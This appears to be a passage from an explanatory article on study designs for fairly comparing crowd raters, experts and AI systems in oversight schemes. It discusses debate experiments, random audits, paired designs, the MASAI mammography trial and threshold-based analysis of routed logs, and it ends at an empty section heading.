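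The timing of the conditions could have biased the comparison. The team collected data from February to August 2023 but developed consultancy only in June and added AI debaters in July. Some participants left and others joined. Those who stayed became more experienced, which could have made them better at judging consultancy, but also better at deceiving judges when they acted as consultants. When regular feedback sessions began, participants already had plenty of practice with human debates but were still learning to handle consultancy. These influences would shift the results in different directions, and nobody can tell from the totals which was strongest.

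Michael and colleagues checked part of this with a statistical model that allows judges to differ in skill. Its estimates imply that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy. The difference remained statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.049). The model accounts for who judged, but not for when they judged or how much practice they had had. I would treat the 10-point difference as good evidence that debate helped in this setting, but weak evidence of how much it helped.

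The paper also reports that judges were right in 88% of the human debates in which they ended up at least 95% confident. Comparing this selective accuracy with consultancy's 74% would overstate debate's advantage as 14 points, because the 74% includes every verdict, as does debate's overall 84%. The 88% does show that judges were overconfident, since they should have been right at least 95% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

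Participants in the 2022 experiment were also overconfident. When they used the model on MMLU, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were right. Across all 100 questions, 78% were right, so keeping only the most confident answers raised accuracy by just three percentage points.

The judges were also an unusual group. Of the 19 people who debated and judged, 12 were on New York University's debating team and six belonged to the research team. That limits how far the results apply to crowd raters, even if the comparison between conditions is sound. Two earlier experiments with short debates on QuALITY found no significant benefit. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy figures across the studies, because the questions were selected somewhat differently and the earlier judges could skim the story.

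### Debating COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved from stories to COVID-19, on which people already have strong opinions. GPT-4o argued for and against claims such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Human judges rated each claim true or false before and after three fixed rounds of debate or consultancy. Half of the judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

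GPT-4o also screened the claims, including for whether the false version was plausible and whether the wording gave the answer away. The researchers then chose 121 by hand. This selection changes the population of claims, but it didn't use the judges' answers, so it can't cause the regression to the mean that affects a reused baseline.

The choice of judges is more troubling. The team started with 650 people, shortlisted 158 and gave consultancy tasks to 68. It then picked 51 of those 68 to judge the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice, which could give debate an advantage even if the method itself had no effect.

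The judges gave initial answers before hearing any arguments, and these answers allow a partial check. The last column of the table subtracts the lead the debate sessions already had at that point.

| Judges | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after | Debate's final lead | Lead after subtracting the initial difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 | 8.3 |
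| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 | 2.0 |

Most of the overall advantage remains after the subtraction. Among sceptics, however, more than half of the final lead existed before the debates began, and even the full 4.7-point lead was not statistically significant. The subtraction is also seriously limited because it can't remove an advantage that doesn't appear in people's initial answers. Thoughtful people may be no better at guessing whether a claim is true but much better at using a good argument once they hear one.

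Restricting the consultancy results to the 51 people who did both tasks would make the two groups of judges identical, but it wouldn't remove the effect of practice. It could also introduce a new bias against debate, because the researchers chose those people partly for doing well in their consultancy sessions, and some of them may have done well by chance.

Rahman and colleagues also removed incomplete and suspiciously quick sessions, leaving 448 of each type. Removing careless work is sensible, but when the filter is applied after the session, the method being tested can affect which sessions are removed. If debates are more tiring to read and careless judges give up halfway, the remaining debate sessions will come from more careful people, even if the two groups of judges were the same to begin with.

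The result's reach is also limited because the researchers made the consultant argue for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time. In the paper's detailed results, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. A company whose AI adviser is usually right therefore shouldn't expect debate to add 10 points. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case for similar reasons.

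### Experts who only rule out answers

Sandwiching needs an expert who knows the answer, which is a problem when a question spans several fields. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be confident that the heart isn't the cause. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*.

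Yin and colleagues' method applies to multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives the answer, while a "no", which they call a *complementary label*, rules out that option.

Suppose there are K options, and let q be the share of questions with a "no" on which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The estimate is

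accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

An AI system that answers four-option questions correctly 70% of the time avoids the ruled-out option whenever it is right and two-thirds of the time when it is wrong. So q = 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

This works because the specialist is chosen at random. If a hospital instead sent each case to the specialist whose field looked most relevant, the specialists would mostly rule out tempting options, which are the ones an AI system tends to pick when it is wrong. If 60% of the system's errors matched the ruled-out option, rather than one third, q would fall to 0.82 and the estimated accuracy to 46%. The system would look far worse even though it had not changed. Sensible routing causes the same problem in comparisons of crowds and experts.

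Random assignment costs more judgments because each "no" carries less information than a full answer. To be as precise as with 100 full answers, an analyst needs

100 × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

complementary labels, which is about 386 in the four-option example. With 16 options and an accuracy of 22%, roughly the situation in one of the paper's tests on Japanese company reports, it is about 6,500. Yin and colleagues therefore also combine complementary labels with whatever full answers are available, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the combined estimate was 77.97%, the same as the score from the complete answer key. On GPQA, which has fewer questions, it was 65.1% compared with 59.5%.

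The researchers generated the "yes" and "no" answers in these tests from existing answer keys, with no specialists taking part. The tests therefore support the mathematics but don't measure how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out the heart. Yin and colleagues list biased or uncertain specialists and overlapping fields as problems for later work. The method also measures the accuracy of whoever answered the original question, so researchers could use it to score crowd raters as well as AI systems.

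### Judging research proposals

Some questions have no answer key even in principle. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Such judgments matter if AI systems are to do safety research themselves, because a person or an AI system has to choose which ideas to pursue.

The test consists of 92 pairs. To get labels on which researchers would agree, the team had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the labels in which they reported "strong" confidence. An experienced researcher agrees with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%.

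Some filter of this kind is needed, because a model can't be right or wrong about a pair on which researchers split evenly. But the filter also favours people in the comparison, since it selects pairs on which the researchers felt sure. Suppose it removed half of the original pairs, and both the researchers and the model would have scored at chance on those. The 17-point gap would then shrink to 8.5 points over all the pairs. The filtered figure measures only how well a model recognises the choices that researchers find clear.

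With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The discussion stage also makes the labels harder to interpret. Researchers may agree more afterwards because they noticed something they had missed, or because one of them was persuasive.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong raised a different objection to *TASTE*, estimating that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. If so, the test compares the quick impressions of people and AI models, and either might do much better with a day to look into each proposal.

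## Designs that make the comparison fair from the start

Researchers who plan a comparison before the judging starts can avoid most of the selection problems described so far. They can have the crowd and the experts judge the same items, take a random sample of the items routed to one group and send it to the other, or randomly assign items to whole oversight schemes. These designs differ greatly in cost and don't all suit the same research question.

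### Both groups judge the same items

In a *paired design*, crowd raters and experts judge every item in the study without seeing each other's answers. The items can be a random sample of the company's supply. Researchers don't have to measure difficulty, because both groups get the same mix of easy and hard items. If they also record which items the router would have flagged, they can use the same judgments to calculate how much better the experts do on all items, flagged items and unflagged items.

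If the groups' mistakes are unrelated within the easy items and within the hard ones, a paired study of the 1,000 items in the example would give these counts on average.

| | Crowd right | Crowd wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 841 | 103 |
| Experts wrong | 39 | 17 |

The estimated lead is (103 − 39) / 1,000 = 6.4 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The usual significance test, *McNemar's test*, uses only the 142 items on which one group is right and the other wrong. If the groups were equally accurate, these items should split about evenly. The test statistic is

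(103 − 39)² / (103 + 39) = 28.8,

and chance alone would push it above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

If each group judges its own random set of items instead, the analyst needs a test for independent proportions, as *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* explains. The study also needs about 610 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6.4-point lead, compared with about 270 for a paired study. Pairing reduces the number of judgments less, from about 610 to 540, so it mainly saves answer-key entries. It saves more judgments when both groups tend to fail on the same items. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* gives a similar reason for preferring paired designs in medicine, where comparing two tests on the same person can reduce variability.

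When items are plentiful and judgments are expensive, one compromise is to collect both judgments on only some of the items. Medical researchers sometimes give each person one of two screening tests at random and give only a small fraction the other test too. According to *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, this takes about as many tests as a fully paired study but twice as many people. AI outputs cost almost nothing to produce, so doubling their number adds little expense as long as the answer key doesn't have to cover them all.

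McNemar's test has a weakness when a few people do most of the judging. It treats the items as a random sample but takes the raters as given. A *mixed model* allows for both:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + β × expert + item effect + rater effect

Here p is the probability of a correct judgment, μ is a baseline, "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for the crowd, and β is the experts' advantage in log odds. The model treats the item and rater effects as random draws from a larger population of items and people. Suppose individual experts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average accuracy of six experts then estimates the accuracy of experts in general with a standard error of about 2 points, even if the six judge a million items. Only recruiting more experts would reduce that error.

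If a crowd judgment costs 1 unit and an expert judgment costs 10, having both groups judge all 1,000 items costs 11,000 units, compared with 3,160 for ordinary routing. Having both judge a random sample of 270 items costs 2,970. But most items in a random sample are easy, so the study measures how experts perform in a mixed queue, which may differ from how they perform on a long run of flagged items.

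### Crowds and professionals on the same translations

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a paired study of machine translation, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected scores from crowd workers and professional translators for the same translations, on the same scale from 0 to 6. The translations covered 1,418 passages from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each passage had ten versions, two or three by people and the rest by machines.

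The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, but the crowd ranked one of the two human translations from Chinese seventh out of ten. The crowd also used much less of the scale. Its average scores for the German versions ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Harder passages can't explain these differences, because both groups scored the same passages. The annual competition that supplied the translations, by contrast, had rated different subsets of documents for different systems.

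The comparison is less even in other ways. Each version got three professional scores but only one crowd score, and an average of three scores varies less than a single score. This matters little for a system's average over more than a thousand passages, but it favours the professionals when individual passages are compared. Freitag and colleagues used errors marked by six other professionals as the answer key, so nobody was scored against their own labels, though the two professional groups could still share habits from their profession.

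A paired study's result can also go out of date. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the studies supporting crowd evaluation used older translation systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. As AI outputs improve, the remaining errors may be ones that only experts notice.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three groups on the same English–Russian translations from the 2024 competition.

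| Group | Median time per translated passage | Errors found per passage |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators with no required translation training | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 |

The competition's annotators and the in-house evaluators followed the same protocol, yet the in-house group found five times as many errors. The paper concludes that choosing the right annotators may matter even more than the protocol. But the in-house group also spent more than four times as long on each passage, and the professionals used a more detailed marking scheme, so the table can't separate the effect of skill from the effects of time and the marking scheme.

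Later work from the same project, by Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Prompts*, comes closer to a fair comparison. Professional linguists and assessors without translation training marked errors in 600 translations under the same scheme. The researchers used two experts' labels as the answer key and scored a third expert and the assessors against it. When both worked in the same side-by-side layout, the expert's F1 score was 45.5 and the assessors' was 42.8. The assessors' score fell to 37.7 when they saw one translation at a time, a drop of 5.1 points, which is nearly twice their 2.7-point gap with the expert. The expert's lead was larger, 75.3% to 68.0%, when the task was to pick the better of two translations. Since experts also wrote the key, some of the expert's lead on either task may come from shared habits.

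### A random audit of a routed scheme

A company can keep routing and still get a fair comparison by drawing a *random audit sample*, items picked at random and sent to the group the router would not have chosen. In the 1,000-item example, if the company reassigns 10% of each group's items, the crowd gets 24 of the 240 flagged items and the experts get 76 of the 760 unflagged ones.

The raw scores are still misleading, at 88.9% for the experts and 92.4% for the crowd. The analyst corrects them with *inverse-probability weighting*, which divides each correct judgment by the probability that the item went to that group:

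accuracy = (1 / N) × sum of (score / probability)

N is the number of items in the whole supply, and the score is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. An expert judgment on an unflagged item therefore counts ten times.

| | Items | Correct | Probability | Correct after weighting | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, flagged | 216 | 185.8 | 0.9 | 206.4 | 4% |
| Experts, unflagged | 76 | 73.8 | 0.1 | 737.6 | 27% |
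| Crowd, flagged | 24 | 17.2 | 0.1 | 172.0 | 62% |
| Crowd, unflagged | 684 | 637.2 | 0.9 | 708.0 | 7% |

The experts' weighted total is 944 out of 1,000 and the crowd's is 880, so on average the method recovers the true 94.4% and 88.0%. Because the company set the probabilities itself, it can use the method without measuring difficulty or having a theory of how the router works.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Each row of the table contributes

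(share of all items)² × a(1 − a) / n

to the variance of the gap, where a is the group's accuracy on those items and n is the number it judged. The four contributions add up to 0.00079, and the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points. A 95% interval around the 6.4-point lead would run from about 1 to 12.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the 24 flagged items that went to the crowd. They represent all 240, so one more mistake among them lowers the crowd's estimated accuracy by a percentage point. The crowd's results on flagged items are also the hardest to predict, since it gets only 72% of them right. Exchanging the same percentage in both directions is therefore a poor way to allocate an audit. The table compares some alternatives.

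| What the company does | Cost | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Routes everything, with no audit | 3,160 | No estimate possible |
| Exchanges 24 flagged and 76 unflagged items | 3,628 | 2.8 points |
| Exchanges 46 flagged and 54 unflagged items | 3,232 | 2.5 points |
| Has the crowd judge everything, and experts all flagged items plus 76 random unflagged ones | 4,160 | 1.8 points |
| Has both groups judge everything | 11,000 | 1.2 points |

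Auditing more flagged items and fewer unflagged ones makes the estimate more precise and saves money, because the crowd replaces experts on the flagged items. But if the auditing group's verdict is final, it also leads to fewer correct judgments. The 24-and-76 exchange loses about 3.4 correct judgments on flagged items and gains 3.0 on unflagged ones, while the 46-and-54 exchange loses 4.5 overall. When flagged items are about drug doses, even a few extra mistakes may be unacceptable. The company can then pay for duplicate crowd judgments, as in the fourth row, and keep the experts' verdicts as final.

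Estimates become more precise as audits accumulate. Six months of the 24-and-76 exchange, with 1,000 new items each month, would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points if the groups' skills and the mix of items stayed the same.

The method depends on staff following the random draw. If a supervisor quietly takes the most worrying items back from the crowd, the recorded probabilities are wrong and the crowd looks better than it is. Audit items also need to look like any other item in the queue and be few enough not to change how people judge the rest.

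### Stretching the audit with AI predictions

An AI model can reduce the number of audit judgments that the company needs. Suppose that it predicts, for each of the 240 flagged items, how likely the crowd is to be right. *Prediction-powered inference* combines these predictions with the 24 real results:

estimate = average prediction for all 240 items + average of (result − prediction) for the 24 audited items

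If the predictions average 80% but the crowd's results on the audited items are 8 points lower than predicted, the estimate is 72%. This is the doubly robust estimator with known probabilities, so inaccurate predictions don't bias it. They can make it noisier, so analysts often multiply each prediction by a weight that shrinks towards zero when the predictions are useless.

How much the method saves depends on the correlation r between the predictions and the results. With the best weight, 24 audited items out of 240 become as informative as

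24 / (1 − 0.9r²)

items would be without predictions. A correlation of 0.7 makes them worth about 43. Knowing the difficulty of each item helps surprisingly little. A model that always predicted 95% on easy items and 60% on hard ones would have a correlation of only 0.37, which makes the 24 items worth 27. Even when everyone knows that an item is hard, the crowd's result on it is not far from a coin flip.

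*Active inference* goes further by using the AI to choose which items to audit. Items whose results are harder to predict get a higher chance of selection, and the analyst weights each result by the inverse of that chance. In the example, the company would audit hard flagged items about 2.2 times as often as easy ones, which makes the 24 audited items about as informative as 30. Every item must still have some chance of selection (overlap), because if the AI never selected the items it was sure about, the audit would miss its confident mistakes.

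The same idea can reduce the expert work needed to produce the answer key. An AI model writes a provisional key for all the items, and independent experts check a random sample. The analyst scores each group against the provisional key, then adds the average change in that group's score on the checked items when the independent experts' answers replace the AI's. Each group needs its own correction because the AI's mistakes may resemble the crowd's more than the expert group's.

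### Randomising whole schemes

A company choosing between two complete oversight schemes can randomly assign each item to one of them. Each scheme then runs as it would in normal use, and the company checks a random sample of each scheme's final judgments against the same answer key. The difference between the two shares of correct judgments estimates the difference in accuracy between the schemes.

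A trial that compares whole schemes needs many items, because the choice of scheme changes the outcome on only some of them. In the 1,000-item example, routing is 3.4 points more accurate than the crowd alone, and detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 1,200 items per scheme. A paired study could detect the experts' 14.3-point lead on flagged items with about 120 flagged items. However, the trial's result includes every effect the scheme has on its raters, such as fatigue or a shift in threshold.

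To capture those effects, the company has to assign whole queues or work sessions to one scheme or the other, since a rater who switches between schemes within an hour carries fatigue from one into the other. Judgments in the same queue tend to resemble each other, which multiplies the number of items needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per queue and ρ is the correlation between them. With queues of 50 and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many items.

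The largest example is the MASAI trial in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to a scheme that used AI. In the AI group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were about 7% of that group's examinations. The radiologists could see the scores. For examinations scoring 8 or more, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after a first look without them.

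*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts of readings and of cancers found at screening.

| | AI-supported scheme | Standard double reading |
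|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 6.7-point difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and the AI-supported scheme needed 44% fewer readings. The same 16 radiologists read for both schemes, so the difference in sensitivity is between schemes rather than between radiologists. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

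The trial also can't show which part of the scheme helped. For women in the AI group, it changed the number of readers and gave those readers risk scores, marks and an instruction to recall nearly everyone in the top 1% of risk. Hernström and colleagues explain that they combined these deliberately because they wanted radiologists to know how likely cancer was, and so raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This shift in threshold would distort a comparison of raters, but here it was part of the treatment. A further trial could separate the parts by randomly giving some radiologists the marks without the reduction in readings.

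*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, analysed roughly the first 80,000 women in a randomised trial. In the AI group, examinations with two readers yielded 72.3 cancers per 1,000 and those with one reader yielded 1.0. The AI had sent the examinations most likely to show cancer to two readers, so an analyst who ignored the random assignment and compared only these two rates could wrongly conclude that two radiologists are about seventy times as good as one.

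Even in a randomised trial, measured sensitivity depends on which cancers have been diagnosed. The published rates imply about 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, bringing the totals of known cancers to about 420 and 355. Random groups of almost equal size should have had similar totals, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The AI-supported scheme probably found some cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer, or might never have caused harm. It found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. The result is still favourable, but the sensitivities of 80.5% and 73.8% were not measured on equivalent sets of cancers.

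Studies that look alike may also test different things. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports MASAI's 29% increase in cancers found alongside a 4% increase in ScreenTrustCAD, a paired trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. It calculates an average across these two trials and a Korean study but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

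### Keeping the other conditions equal

Random assignment and pairing deal with which items each group judges. The groups can still differ in what they know and how they work.

*QUADAS-C*, a tool for finding bias in comparisons of medical tests, includes questions about whether each patient had all the tests or one assigned at random, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. In a study of skill, raters shouldn't know the other group's answer or whether the router flagged the item, and the people who write the answer key shouldn't know who gave which judgment. In a trial of a whole scheme, raters should have the information they will have in practice, because hiding it would test a scheme that nobody plans to use. For this reason, the radiologists in MASAI knew which group each woman was in.

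The answer key should come from people outside both groups, or from something other than opinion, such as an error planted in advance or MASAI's pathology reports. The roles of annotator and judge can easily overlap. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators labelled 20,000 social media comments, and a team of four settled the disagreements, including two of the project's most experienced annotators. This is a sensible way to produce good labels, but the labels would be a poor standard for testing those same annotators.

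Researchers can give crowd workers and experts the same time limit, instructions and software, which isolates skill, or let each group work as it normally does, which measures what a customer would get. Small improvements made during a study can make either comparison unfair. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, some students appeared to have misread the guidelines, so the researchers added a warning to the crowd workers' interface, which gave the crowd help that the students hadn't had.

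The number of crowd raters compared with one expert can determine whether the crowd or the expert scores higher. Suppose the example's crowd accuracies, 95% on easy items and 60% on hard ones, are for single raters who make mistakes independently.

| Who judges each item | Cost per item | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd rater | 1 | 95.0% | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 99.3% | 64.8% | 92.4% |
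| Majority of nine | 9 | 100.0% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| One expert | 10 | 98.0% | 80.0% | 94.4% |

One expert easily beats one crowd rater, but nine crowd raters voting together do at least as well overall and cost slightly less. The expert is still clearly better on the hard items. Real crowds would gain less from voting, because people who believe the same myth make the same mistake. A comparison of individual skill should test one expert against one crowd rater, while a comparison of value for money should give both groups the same budget.

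Researchers also need to decide how to score skipped items before they see any results, because several scoring rules are defensible and they can favour different raters. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* extends the estimand framework to diagnostic tests. Under this framework, researchers define what they want to estimate and how they will handle events that disrupt the measurement. MASAI had such a rule. When the AI software failed on 342 examinations in its group, radiologists read them in the standard way, and the women stayed in the AI group for the analysis. Similarly, if a company's oversight scheme would pass a skipped item to somebody else, the company could count that person's answer towards the scheme's score. If the study is about individual skill, researchers can require an answer to every item and ask for a confidence rating.

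### What a report should state

Published comparisons often leave out what readers need. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* examined 100 medical studies and found that only 41 described a method for comparing the tests' accuracy. Only 16 included a diagram of how participants moved through the study, and seven of those diagrams showed none of the tests under comparison. A report comparing crowds with experts should state:

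- where the items came from, how many the researchers dropped at each step, and why
- who or what decided which group judged each item, with the probabilities if chance played a part
- whether the reported difference applies to all items, flagged items, unflagged items or whole schemes
- how many people were in each group, how the researchers chose them, and what time, pay, tools and information they had
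- whether each judgment came from one person or from a vote, and what it cost
- who wrote the answer key, what they could see, and which items they checked
- how many items each group skipped, how the researchers scored the skips, and when they chose that rule
- each group's results on flagged and unflagged items separately, the number of items on which only one group was right if both judged them, and a margin of error that allows for chance in both the items and the raters

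## What can be recovered from records that were already routed

Most companies that want to know whether their experts are worth the money have never run a random audit. They have a log of each item, the group that judged it, the verdict and perhaps the router's score. If a company also has an answer key written by people outside both groups, what it can learn depends mainly on whether anyone else judged the items that went to the experts.

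Palomba and colleagues base their framework for AI systems that hand cases to humans on two scenarios. In the first, the company has the AI's answer to every case, including those the AI handed over. Platforms that add human moderators to an AI system are usually in this position, because running the AI on every post costs little. In the second, each case has only one answer, from either the AI or a human. This happens when a hospital lets an AI take over some of its doctors' patients, because no doctor gave an opinion on the patients the AI took.

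### When the first answer is still on file

In the first scenario, both potential outcomes are known for every item the AI handed over, so the effect of the handover on those items is the humans' accuracy minus the AI's. Calculating it doesn't require the router's scores or a theory of how the router works.

The company can even do without the AI's individual answers if it knows the two totals. Dividing the scheme's gain in accuracy by the share of items flagged recovers the effect. For the Gemini fact-checking scheme, which flagged 14.6% of the sentences, this gives

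(89.3 − 87.7) / 0.146 = 11.0 points.

Jain and colleagues measured 10.8 points directly, and the difference comes from rounding. Rounding can cause a larger error when a router flags very little. Two totals rounded to one decimal place can misstate the gain by 0.1 points. That shifts this estimate by 0.7 points, but would shift it by 10 points if the router had flagged only 1% of the sentences.

A company that escalates items to experts when crowd raters disagree is also in the first scenario, with the crowd in the AI's place. It has both crowd and expert verdicts on every escalated item, so it can directly calculate the experts' lead on those items, but not on the other items or overall.

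When items are escalated because raters disagreed, the crowd's accuracy on them can mean the accuracy of the recorded vote or of a new vote by different raters. Suppose each of three raters has a 90% chance of being right about a yes-or-no item, independently of the others. When they split two to one, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than a single rater. Three new raters voting on the same item would be right 97% of the time. An expert who is right 94% of the time is therefore 4 points more accurate than the recorded vote but 3 points less accurate than a new one. The log gives the expert's 4-point advantage, which is the right figure for deciding whether to escalate a split vote, but it would be unfair to use it to judge the crowd's general ability on such items.

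### Comparing items on either side of the threshold

When every item has only one answer, from either the crowd or an expert, the company can compare items just above and just below the router's cutoff. If the router sends experts every item with at least a 50% chance of being hard, an item at 51% goes to an expert and an item at 49% goes to the crowd, although the two are about equally difficult. This is a *regression discontinuity design*, which Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced in 1960 to study the effects of public recognition on students.

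Let s be the router's score, k the threshold, and Y whether the judgment in the log was right. The experts' lead at the threshold is

lim(s↓k) E[Y | s] − lim(s↑k) E[Y | s],

the average accuracy as the score approaches the threshold from above, minus the average accuracy as it approaches from below.

The limits matter because a wide comparison brings back the difficulty problem. Suppose the router's probabilities are correct and the analyst compares items scored from 50% to 70% with items scored from 30% to 50%. About 60% of the first set are hard, and the experts get 87.2% of that set right. About 40% of the second set are hard, and the crowd gets 81.0% of that set right. The experts appear to lead by 6.2 points, but their lead at the threshold is 11.5. Even this wide comparison shows the experts ahead, whereas they are 7.2 points behind in the raw scores from the same log. To account for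 the difference in difficulty, analysts fit a line to the results on each side, usually giving the nearest items the most weight, and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

The method needs the router's scores, or at least the order in which it ranked the items. It also assumes *continuity*, meaning each group's average accuracy would change gradually as the score passes the threshold. A supervisor who moves worrying items across the threshold so that an expert will see them violates this assumption. Palomba and colleagues mention that experts could also violate it by trying harder because they know an item was deferred. The jump in accuracy at the threshold would then still show what the company gains by flagging an item, but part of the gain would come from the extra effort.

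Continuity is easier to believe when the score is partly random. The Gemini scheme flagged sentences on which the AI's most common verdict came up in 62% of runs or fewer. A sentence with a long-run figure of 65% would still be flagged in nearly 40% of batches of fifty runs, so chance partly determines which sentences near the cutoff are flagged.

No log can prove continuity, because it contains no expert verdicts below the threshold and no crowd verdicts above it. Analysts can look for signs of trouble:

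- If staff push items over the line, there will be unusually many items just above it and few just below.
- Features that the choice of rater can't affect, such as an item's length or topic, shouldn't jump at the threshold.
- Accuracy usually shouldn't jump at a made-up threshold where nothing changes hands.

Palomba and colleagues also tested for a jump in a "placebo outcome", which they generated by flipping a simulated coin for each item. This check seems weak, because the coin flips are unrelated to the items and would show no jump however badly somebody had tampered with the routing.

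### How well the threshold method worked

Palomba and colleagues had both human and AI answers for their test items but hid half of them to try out the threshold method, so we can check its estimates. When humans take slightly more of the items, the change in total accuracy shows how much better or worse they are than the AI on those extra items. The table gives the humans' estimated lead at three thresholds, followed in brackets by their actual average lead on the fifth of items around each threshold. It uses the most accurate system for each dataset.

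| Dataset | Humans take 80% | Humans take 50% | Humans take 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10,000 test items | −35.6* (−34) | +28.8 (+24) | +37.2* (+41) |
| Galaxy Zoo images, about 2,000 | −15.3* (−18) | −20.6* (−16) | +21.1 (+7) |
| Hate speech, about 5,000 | 0.0 (−2) | −9.2 (−4) | +34.8* (+23) |

An asterisk marks estimates that passed the researchers' strict significance test. The method did well on the synthetic data. It showed that the AI was far better on threshold items when humans took most of the work, and that humans were far better when they took little of it.

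The method's own checks failed on the Galaxy Zoo dataset, where the task is to sort galaxies by shape, although the estimates there also look reasonable. The made-up thresholds produced significant jumps, and most tests found a break in the distribution of scores at the real thresholds. This happened without any tampering, because the router gave very many images nearly the same score, so a tiny change in score could mean a large change in accuracy. Palomba and colleagues advise taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

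The hate speech data passed the checks but show how little power the method has. Palomba and colleagues tested seven systems at nine thresholds, and only one of the 63 estimates was significant. When they used the AI's hidden answers and took the simple difference on flagged items, 69 of 70 estimates passed the same test. For the best system with humans taking a tenth of the items, the published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 8.5 points for the threshold estimate and 2.7 for the simple difference. The one significant threshold estimate, 34.8 points, is also probably too high, because when power is low an estimate often has to be exaggerated to pass a strict test. The humans' actual lead was about 30 points on the tenth they took and 17 on the next tenth, so at the boundary it should have been between the two.

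A company that uses both a crowd and experts would have the same difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 11.5-point lead in the 1,000-item example, it would need about 160 items on each side of the threshold if it could just compare averages. Fitting a line to each side and comparing the two lines at the threshold takes about four times as many, or about 650 per side. If 50 items a month fall close enough to the threshold on each side, collecting them would take 13 months.

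A threshold that has moved is more informative. Suppose the company flagged items scored above 50% in spring and, after a budget cut, only those above 70% in autumn. Items scored between 50% and 70% went to experts in spring and to the crowd in autumn, so comparing the two seasons shows how much more accurate the experts were across that whole band, about 13 percentage points. This works if the raters and the supply of items stayed the same. The company can partly check this by looking at items scored below 50%, which the crowd judged in both seasons. If the crowd's accuracy on those items changed, something other than the threshold caused the change.

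Palomba and colleagues use thresholds partly because they consider it impractical or unethical to hand cases over at random. This objection seems too strong for most oversight work, where a random audit can use duplicate judgments.

### When chance decides who handles an item

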